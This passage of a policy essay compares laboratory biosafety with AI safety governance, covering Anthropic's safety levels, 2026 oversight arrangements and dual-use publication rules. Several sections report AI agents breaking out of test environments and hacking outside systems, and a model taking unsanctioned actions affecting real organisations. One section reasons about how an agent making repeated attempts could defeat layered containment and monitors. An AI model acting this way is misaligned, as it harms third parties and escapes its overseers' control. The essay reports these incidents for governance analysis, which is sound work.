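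Canada's system records near misses as well as infections. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports 928 notifications from 2016 to 2022, of which 361 were confirmed exposures. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 exposure incidents affecting 132 people in 2024, a rate of 67.5 incidents per 1,000 active licences. That rate is one of the few figures with a proper denominator, though a licence can cover a small clinic or a large research institute.

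The select agent programme allows a similar calculation for the United States. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that CDC received 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. In 2010, 10,639 people had approval to work with select agents. If that number was about the same in all seven years, the rate was

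11 ÷ (10,639 × 7) ≈ 0.00015 infections per person per year,

or about one and a half for every 10,000 approved workers. This is reassuring as far as it goes. Some of these people rarely handled a dangerous organism, so the risk to those who did so daily was higher, and seven years is too short to reveal the rare accident that starts an epidemic.

Nobody can do this calculation for the world, because the number of BSL-3 laboratories is unknown. The United States alone had 1,362 in 2008. The lack of such counts also makes the relative danger of different organisms hard to judge. Organisms in risk group 2 caused 81% of the infections in Blacksell's review, perhaps because people are careless with them or because far more people handle them.

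### Will accidents become more common?

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* that people who worry about AI and biology have focused on deliberate misuse and neglected accidents. Accidents are a well-documented source of harm, in weapons programmes as well as in legitimate research. AI lets more people attempt advanced biological work, which may increase the total number of accidents even if each laboratory is as careful as before. Some of the newcomers will be hobbyists or poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but have no biosafety officer and little exposure to biosafety rules.

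The argument is plausible, but the size of the increase is a guess. More experiments should mean more accidents only if the risk per experiment stays about the same, and that risk might fall if robots take over work in which people now prick themselves with needles. Automation could also let a mistake continue longer before anyone notices. GovAI therefore wants containment standards for laboratories that run experiments automatically, including conditions under which work must stop until someone reviews it.

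GovAI also wants insurers, funders and investors to check biosafety standards, and AI developers to require a biosafety certificate before they give anyone access to models with high-risk biological abilities. A university could easily obtain a certificate but a hobbyist would struggle to, which is partly the intention. However, the people GovAI is most concerned about could use an open-weight model without a certificate. The requirement would work better against carelessness in established laboratories, which have more to lose.

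Its remaining proposal is a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI. CITI Program (2026), a provider of research training, notes that NIH's draft policy includes a similar idea for biology in general, a centre that would analyse incident data. Either would be more useful if it also counted the laboratories and the hours worked in them. Without those figures, a rise in reports could mean that laboratories had become more dangerous, that there were more of them, or that they were reporting more of their incidents.

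## Does the biosafety comparison hold for AI?

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are the most direct borrowing from biosafety. Anthropic (2023) introduced them in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a public promise about how it would handle models that could cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths. Anthropic modelled the levels "loosely" on the American biosafety levels.

### AI Safety Levels

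Anthropic copied the principle that precautions should increase with the danger. As in biology, each level included everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | What the model can do | To train or store the model | To let anyone use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ASL-1** | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | No precautions | No precautions |
| **ASL-2** | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves, and tests for ASL-3 abilities | A usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, a way to report problems |
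| **ASL-3** | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act on its own to a limited degree | Security that should stop criminals and make theft expensive for a state | Safeguards that experts have tried and failed to defeat, automatic detection of misuse, monitored logs of internal use |
| **ASL-4 and above** | Left for later | Left for later | Left for later |

Anthropic distinguished containment risks, which come from merely possessing a model, from deployment risks, which come from using it. Containment risks include theft of the weights and a model escaping during internal use. Its policy therefore applied long before release, and Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to become too dangerous for the company's containment measures.

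Anthropic meant the levels to describe precautions, but it also allowed people to speak of "an ASL-3 model", the same confusion found in biology when people speak of "a BSL-3 virus". According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company restricted the term "ASL" to precautions in October 2024. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below it, because it had found that dangerous abilities do not appear in neat groups.

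Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for some models in May 2025. That month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, so the safeguards no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that mass misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak. American biosecurity rules are stricter about insiders, since everyone who works with a select agent needs approval after an FBI background check.

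A much bigger change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In a post explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) argued that the highest levels might demand precautions no company could put in place alone. It had also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The July 2026 version uses ASLs only as names for the safeguards on existing models. For more capable models, Anthropic now asks what argument a developer should be able to make to show that the risk is low.

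Anthropic also changed its position on competitors. In 2023 it wrote that another company's dangerous model would not make its own dangerous model acceptable. It now argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead, but it can still choose to pause at any time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about such constraints is better than making a promise the company would not keep.

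That may be right, but biosafety works differently, since a laboratory cannot remove its airlocks just because a rival has none. Biosafety offers a better precedent for the move away from fixed levels, as the WHO also replaced its four levels with something closer to case-by-case assessment. In both fields, the drawback is that outsiders find it harder to check an argument than a list of requirements. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment.

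### Is the hazard known in advance?

A laboratory that orders tuberculosis bacteria knows what it will receive, but a developer learns what a model can do only by training and testing it. Anthropic noted this difference in 2023, saying that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built.

Its first solution was a safety margin. Anthropic measured training in "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computing power. It planned to test a model each time this amount had grown fourfold, using tests that would raise the alarm at one-sixth of the dangerous amount. Suppose that danger begins at an amount T and that a model passes a test just below the alarm, at T/6. By the next test it can have reached at most

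4 × T/6 ≈ 0.67T,

which is still below T. The arithmetic works only if the developer can predict how abilities grow with computing power. Anthropic found in its first year that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not predict such margins with confidence. It removed the requirement.

Testing has since become harder. By early 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

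The better comparison is therefore with recombinant DNA in 1974, when biologists did not know whether their new organisms would be dangerous. They postponed some of the work and later ran direct tests. The results were still relevant years afterwards because *E. coli* had not changed much.

### Does the thing inside look for a way out?

An AI agent can search for a gap in its containment, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. Pathogens evolve but do not plan, and SARS escaped from laboratories because people mishandled samples and spills.

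An agent can also ignore limits that no barrier enforces. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs, or about 21%. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, so these runs are poor evidence of its skill at breaking out, but they do show that it often went beyond the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames this incident and the company's own earlier ones partly on poor operational security, and partly on its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

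This difference undermines the usual reasoning about layers of protection. Suppose that two independent barriers each fail once in 100 challenges. A single spill gets past both with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If an agent makes 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.63.

The numbers are illustrative and probably overstate how well the barriers work, since an agent can learn from failed attempts and concentrate on the weaker barrier. On this point, AI developers can learn more from security engineers, who expect an intelligent opponent, than from biosafety officers.

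The 2023 policy did not allow for this. Anthropic thought even simple measures would probably stop an ASL-3 model from stealing its own weights, so it aimed the containment measures at that level mostly at human thieves. None of the known incidents of 2026 involved a model stealing its own weights, but relying on simple measures after them would be unwise.

### Can anyone detect an escape, or undo it?

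AI developers have an advantage over biologists in detecting escapes, because computers can record everything an agent does. Laboratory escapes often go unnoticed until someone falls ill, whereas OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes of the September escape.

Records help only if somebody searches the right ones. In July Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found a set of transcripts it had overlooked, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. That break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, longer than the brucellosis leak in Lanzhou.

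Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. No biologist could go back over years of laboratory work in this way. But a Claude model judging the conduct of Claude models could have missed the same things they did.

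How hard an escape is to undo depends on what got out. A developer can stop an escaped AI agent, and the owners of hacked systems can usually restore them. Health authorities can sometimes stop an outbreak too, as they did in Beijing in 2004 after 11 infections. The release or theft of model weights is harder to undo than either, because nobody can find and delete every copy.

### Copying, storage and the source of the danger

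A virus can copy itself only inside living cells. Model weights do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable chips, but people can copy them perfectly and send them anywhere. A large model's file size makes its weights harder to steal, because a strict limit on outgoing data could stretch the transfer to years, while a thief can carry a vial out in a pocket. A developer that still controls every copy can also delete them all, which is easier than being sure that no forgotten vial remains in a freezer.

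In a pathogen laboratory, the main danger to contain is the organism. An AI model can cause harm through its weights, its answers or its actions, and a barrier against one of these may not prevent harm from the others. For example, a filter on answers does not stop an agent from deleting files. Anthropic's distinction between possessing and using a model was a sensible response to this problem, and the biosafety levels have no exact equivalent.

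### Can a contained model be useful?

A virologist can finish an experiment inside a BSL-4 laboratory and publish the result without the live virus ever leaving. Some AI work can also be done in isolation, such as OpenAI's offline training and many tests of dangerous abilities.

A commercial model is different because its answers and actions are the product. A customer who wants an agent to repair software has to let it change the software. Full containment is therefore practical during some stages of a model's life, but a company that never lifted it would have little to sell.

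### What would a disabled strain be?

Biologists in the 1970s relied on secure rooms and also bred *E. coli* that could not survive outside the laboratory. An AI equivalent would be a model that stays safe even after it gets out.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not make it harmless if its weights are stolen. Anthropic estimated in 2023 that someone with the weights could almost certainly remove such training for less than 1% of the cost of training the model. Removing dangerous material from the training data, as the BioTIER researchers propose, is more promising because someone would have to put the missing knowledge back. A developer could also use a weaker model for the riskiest experiments. Keeping a model on the developer's servers makes users depend on those servers, but a thief who takes the weights can run the model on others.

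None of these methods has a numerical standard like the one the NIH Guidelines set for weakened bacteria, so a developer cannot easily decide how much physical containment a safer model could replace.

| Feature | Laboratory pathogens | AI models | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard known before work begins** | Usually | Only after training and testing, and sometimes not even then | Partly; new organisms are the better parallel |
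| **Looks for a way out** | No | Sometimes | No |
| **Copying and storage** | Copies itself in living cells; a vial is easy to hide | People make perfect copies, but the file is large and needs chips | Partly |
| **Escape can be detected** | Often only once someone falls ill | Within minutes, if monitors work and people act on them | Partly; AI has the advantage |
| **Escape can be reversed** | Sometimes, by quarantine | Usually for a hacked system, never reliably for leaked weights | Partly |
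| **Source of the danger** | Mostly the organism | Weights, answers and actions | Partly; each needs its own barrier |
| **Useful under full containment** | Yes, for most research | Yes for some training and tests, rarely for customers | Partly |
| **Disabled strain** | Tested strains with a numerical standard | Partial substitutes and no agreed standard | Barely |

Biosafety is therefore a reasonable guide to organising work on powerful AI models but a poor guide to containing them, so AI developers may learn more from its institutions than from physical barriers such as airlocks.

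### How far do AI rules reach inside a company?

American biosafety rules, such as registration for select agents and committee review of recombinant DNA research, apply while the organism is still in the laboratory. AI companies face much weaker duties before they release a model.

California's SB 53 partly covers internal use, but each developer decides what goes into its own safety plan, and a company does not need state approval before it trains or uses a powerful model. An equivalent law in biology would require each laboratory to publish a biosafety manual but let the laboratory decide what the manual contains.

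The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that a company places on the European market. Developers can sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The duties for the most powerful models start during development, but it is less clear how far they apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use. Anthropic says that SB 53 and the Code are among the rules that have begun to require developers to write frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and that voluntary policies like its own helped inspire these rules.

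Under the June executive order's voluntary framework, the government tests a model shortly before its public release, according to Goryachev (2026) in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. A model that is never released would therefore not be tested under the framework.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document of 29 September calls for controls during training as well as deployment, including controls to stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that the controls work, an outside auditor would check them again, and an independent board committee would oversee everyone involved.

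The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| **End of 2026** | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| **End of 2026** | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
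| **End of 2026** | Make public a plan, with dates, for technical controls |
| **End of January 2027** | Bring its own minimum standards for these controls into force |
| **End of January 2027** | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The accord deals with the right stage of a model's life and responds to things that went wrong in 2026, but it is much weaker as an institution. The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies set their own minimum standards, and none of the five commitments requires anyone to publish the findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet.

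The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the fair question of who will audit the auditors, though Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules for auditors.

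Biosafety relies on self-policing too, since a university appoints its own biosafety committee. But the committee includes outsiders and publishes its minutes, and NIH's money gives the university a reason to comply. The government can also suspend the registration of a laboratory that works with select agents. The accord has no comparable penalty.

### What could an outside reviewer confirm?

METR's reviews of Anthropic give some idea of what an outside auditor might achieve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the catastrophic risks from its models, including their possible misalignment. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic is less sure of its safeguards, which it considers only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were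 thoroughly misaligned without anyone knowing.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

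METR thought the models were still fairly weak, but it did not vouch for the safeguards meant to contain them as a laboratory contains a pathogen. Its assessment is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but is little evidence about the safety of stronger ones.

The reviewers could compare the public report with Anthropic's internal version, and examples missing from the public one made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they worked only from the internal report, so they could not check it against the company's systems and records. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it did neither and that no conclusion changed, but readers still have to take that right into account.

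METR received extensive non-public data and a private version of the report for a second review, which covered the risks from automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Even a reviewer with deep access could not settle whether a model had reached a particular level, and a system of levels depends on being able to make that judgment.

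Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, as well as company hardware and a place to work. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic will have no veto over the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a smaller, earlier exercise, a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally.

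Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, which is the main difference between it and a select agent inspector. An evaluator who finds a serious problem can publish it or complain, but cannot order Anthropic to stop. Still, it would go too far to call the reviews worthless, since METR published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen. This access would be more useful if the law guaranteed it and the evaluator could report to someone with the power to halt the work.

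### Do virologists face stricter oversight?

The virologist Angela Rasmussen thinks AI companies have little standing to lecture biologists about safety. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) satirizes the year's AI incidents by imagining virology laboratories that keep leaking new viruses. One laboratory infects a competitor and later the government of Australia, while another boasts of a virus so dangerous that only a select group may know about it. A bystander keeps asking why nobody regulates these people. Rasmussen points out that institutions, local and federal authorities, and sometimes international bodies already regulate real virologists, while AI companies largely regulate themselves.

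Rasmussen is right on the main point. A laboratory that lost a select agent would have to tell the government immediately. OpenAI had no such duty after the break-in at Hugging Face, and it could decide for itself when to resume work. It is hard to defend a system that gives the organisation that had the accident so much control over what happens next.

The satire is less fair in other ways. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agent attacks on 30 September, at which METR's president testified (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*), so Congress has not been entirely absent. The government also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, though over possible misuse rather than an escape. Rasmussen's claim that virologists do not take catastrophic risks and are not allowed to is too generous, because SARS escaped from several laboratories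 and the main American rules do not cover some privately funded work. Comparing hacked computers with infected people also exaggerates the harm so far.

A company's poor record does not make its warnings about biology false. The claim that AI could help someone build a biological weapon should be judged on evidence about models and weapons. If the danger is real, it is a reason to oversee both the companies that make the models and the laboratories that handle the organisms.

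### Has biosafety failed too often to be a model?

Another objection is that AI developers should not imitate a field with so many accidents. Hundreds of people have caught infections in laboratories since 2000, and a researcher caught SARS even in a BSL-4 laboratory. If an escape by a very capable AI could be irreversible, a system that keeps escapes rare may not be good enough.

The objection is strong against treating a high biosafety level as proof of safety, but weaker against biosafety as a whole. Nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without biosafety measures, and the study by Dhawan and colleagues suggests that they help. Many failures also came from neglecting known precautions, such as using expired disinfectant in Lanzhou and leaving drains unrepaired at Pirbright. OpenAI's lapse in July was closely similar, because it had not switched on monitors that it already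 used elsewhere.

AI developers could also improve on biosafety by measuring how often accidents happen. Biologists seldom know how much work was done for each accident that occurred, but a developer can count every run. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in roughly 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000. The fourth case showed that this rate was incomplete, but an inspector could ask every company for the same figure and for the number of runs it had not searched.

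## What does the governance of dual-use research suggest about releasing models?

Biosafety rules keep organisms inside a laboratory, but publishing research spreads knowledge beyond it. Those rules therefore do not specify how much of a result to publish when it is both useful and dangerous.

Researchers published a method for making a strain of mousepox that killed mice normally resistant to the virus. The strain was harmless to people, but someone might have tried the technique on smallpox. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, points out that neither the researchers nor the editors could see classified information about smallpox, so they were badly placed to judge the danger. The US government also asked a journal not to publish a 2005 study of how an attacker could poison the milk supply. The authors wanted to show how to protect the milk, and the journal published the study, arguing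 that open inquiry makes the public safer.

In 2004 the US National Research Council's Fink report proposed a more orderly approach. It defined dual-use research broadly, as research that someone could misuse to do substantial damage to health, agriculture, the environment, the economy or national security. It also recommended that universities' biosafety committees watch for such work, but few universities did so.

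The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the government created after the anthrax letters of 2001, later singled out a narrower class called dual-use research of concern. It covers only results that someone could directly misapply to pose a threat. This class seems to be small. Holtcamp describes a survey in which reviewers initially flagged 1.6% of 734 research projects at NIH as possible cases but decided, after a closer look, that none could readily be used to harm the public.

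### The bird flu papers

The board's hardest case came in autumn 2011, when the government asked it to review two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread between people. Health officials had good reason to want to know that the virus could change in this way, but few of them needed to know how to produce the change.

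In December all 23 members of the board voted to recommend that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could only advise. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, its chair said it did not intend to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them. The journals agreed to leave the details out on the condition that those people could get them, and *Science* asked the government for a "written, transparent plan" for sharing them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day moratorium on this kind of work, and the moratorium eventually lasted a year.

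When the board met again at the end of March, the government still had no system for sharing the details. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international way of getting them to the people who needed them and that "no agency was willing to take it on". CTV News reported that withholding information for security reasons also brought it under export control laws, which would have made it impossible to share the redacted data. Redaction would then have kept the details secret, although the board had intended it as a middle course between publication and secrecy.

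After a meeting at the WHO in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity then reversed its decision. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a vote of 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

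The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near future, because neither virus appeared to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States appeared to withhold useful information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could be misused almost at once. They expected its benefits to take longer, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread.

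People disagreed about whether new evidence or necessity had changed the board's mind. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, the microbiologist Richard Ebright, a critic of the experiments, called the decision a practical one. A board member said the board would have preferred to stick with redaction. The evidence probably mattered too, since the members were unanimous only about the paper they considered less dangerous. But without a sharing system, the board could no longer choose redaction, as all 23 members had in December, and anyone who was still worried had to choose between publishing Fouchier's findings and suppressing them.

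The lesson for trusted access to AI models is that the vetting system must exist before anyone needs it. Somebody has to decide who counts as a legitimate user in dozens of countries, check the applicants, run the system and make sure the law allows the sharing. This is hard to do in a few months while a finished paper awaits publication. Even in November 2012, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* left the design of such a system to later discussions.

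Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when it had to switch off two models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality. A developer that starts building its checks when a dangerous model is nearly ready will probably have to choose between admitting everyone and admitting nobody. It would do better to test the checks earlier, on a model where mistakes matter less.

### Two decades of American rules

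The bird flu case also showed that the United States had no general policy for research that could create a pandemic pathogen. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes the policies that followed. Most of them concern gain-of-function research, a loose term for work that gives an organism new or stronger properties.

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
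|---|---|---|
| **2004** | Fink report | Proposed that universities review dual-use research |
| **March 2012** | Policy on dual-use research of concern | Extra review of federally funded work that combined any of 15 listed agents with any of seven effects |
| **February 2013** | H5N1 framework | Health department review of experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka |
| **October 2014** | Funding pause | No new federal money for work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals |
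| **2017** | P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight) | Case-by-case review of work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens |
| **May 2024** | Combined policy | One set of rules for dual-use research of concern and enhanced pathogens |
| **May 2025** | Executive order | Suspended some funding and ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy |
| **July 2026** | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | A funding ban for the most dangerous work and independent review of borderline cases |

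The 2013 framework set seven conditions for funding. Epstein thinks the most important is that the virus could also evolve naturally. If it could not, researchers would be preparing for an epidemic that only their own work was likely to cause. Epstein criticises the 2024 policy for leaving this condition out. A similar condition would suit AI researchers who want to train a model in a dangerous skill to study it. They could first ask whether anyone else is likely to produce such a model.

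The 2014 pause followed safety lapses at CDC and NIH laboratories, none of which involved creating a more dangerous virus. During the pause, agencies could still fund work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The P3CO framework brought back individual review in 2017.

The 2024 policy covered more experiments, although Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that it was narrower than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that it replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories and would take effect in a year. In May 2025, when the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed the executive order intended to replace it.

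The replacement took another 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. Work that might have such a result needs a recommendation from a single independent review body. Researchers must state in writing whether their project falls into either category. If a project unexpectedly becomes banned work, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If a statement is deliberately false, the institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

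The review body may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project raises no concern. If it picks them at random, a researcher who makes three false statements faces an audit of at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.75<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.58,

or 58%. A developer could audit verified users of a powerful model in the same way, by asking a random sample for evidence of what they did with the answers. This would be cheaper than investigating every user, and it might deter people who had lied about their purpose.

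Scientists disagree about the policy. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter controls, but he says in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". It is too early to know how strictly they will apply it. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees.

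These rules depend on federal money, which is a serious weakness if they are used as a template for AI. The 2026 policy goes a little further than its predecessors by requiring institutions that receive federal life-science funding to report their privately funded work of this kind as well. But according to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation. The leading AI companies do not depend on research grants, so a government that copied this approach would have little leverage over them.

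The policy also exempts purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology more generally.

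### Telling the maker first

Computer security has a different custom, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the maker, who writes a patch and sends it to users. The finder publishes the details after a fixed period, normally about 90 days. Without this deadline, the maker could keep the flaw secret and would have less reason to fix it.

OpenAI borrowed from this custom in 2019, when it described the staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, a critic who recreated GPT-2 with Vanya Cohen, appealed to the same custom when he objected that software researchers often wait only about a month, whereas OpenAI was waiting several.

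Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against assuming that what works for software flaws also works for AI. They asked whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it, so those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. How much defenders gain also depends on whether a good fix exists, how many people will work on it and how easily it can reach everyone at risk.

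Software does well on most of these points. Attackers can often find a flaw on their own, so secrecy achieves little. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, and many programs install it automatically. Openness helps defenders more when they can repair a fault quickly, because the danger soon ends but the knowledge still helps prevent similar faults.

Shevlane and Dafoe's counterexample is a 2003 paper showing how someone with an ordinary key to one door in a building could work out the master key for all of them. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Some viruses are even harder to defend against, since there may be no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe also expected many misuses of AI to exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively concluded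 that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant share of cases.

### Why hacking and biology need different release policies

Releasing a model that finds software flaws is a little like publishing every flaw it can find at once, before the software's makers know about most of them. The custom of telling makers first therefore supports an early period of restricted access, such as Project Glasswing. But that custom also includes a deadline, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted releases lack.

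Shevlane and Dafoe wrote when people still found most software flaws one at a time. If Anthropic published the details of every unrepaired flaw in its backlog after 90 days, attackers would probably get thousands of useful leads. A deadline encourages repairs only when the software's maker has enough staff to do them.

A biological vulnerability often has no maker who can be told about it, and the human immune system can't be patched the way software can. The board's 2012 draft report suggested that delaying publication of a finding might be right until countermeasures were tested and widely available. That could take years, so a fixed release date makes little sense for a model that helps with the most dangerous biology.

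| | Model that finds software flaws | Model that assists dangerous biology |
|---|---|---|
| **Can defenders repair the weakness?** | Usually, if someone has time to write the patch | Sometimes, after long work on a vaccine or drug |
| **How does the repair reach people?** | Often by automatic update, though some old devices never get one | By manufacturing doses and treating people one at a time |
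| **Do defenders need the same ability?** | Yes, because they must find a flaw to fix it | For some vaccine research and surveillance, but rarely for the most dangerous details |
| **Suitable release** | Makers and maintainers first, then wider access on a published schedule | Verified scientists only, with the most dangerous abilities withheld until a defence works |

Restricting biological models hinders vaccine researchers, who need some of the same knowledge as attackers. The majority of the board made a similar point about the H5N1 papers. This favours narrow limits like those in the BioTIER proposal, which would leave most biology open to everyone.

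The size of the danger is also uncertain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the evidence on how much AI helps people with risky biology. In one study, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. But in a randomised trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. Practical skill was still a barrier in that trial, though the models it tested are now well over a year old, so it is weak evidence about today's strongest models.

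Some of the people who seek such help are already skilled. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic reported finding between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people used its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. In two, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic found it hard to determine intent and concluded that it would need information about accounts and institutions to verify users. It also reported that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evaded its access controls.

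Developers often defend a release by saying that a rival will soon offer the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every developer expects a rival to release first, all of them will release early. Their rule is a good one while few models have an ability, but it has less force once a rival has published comparable weights.

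### How a model differs from a paper

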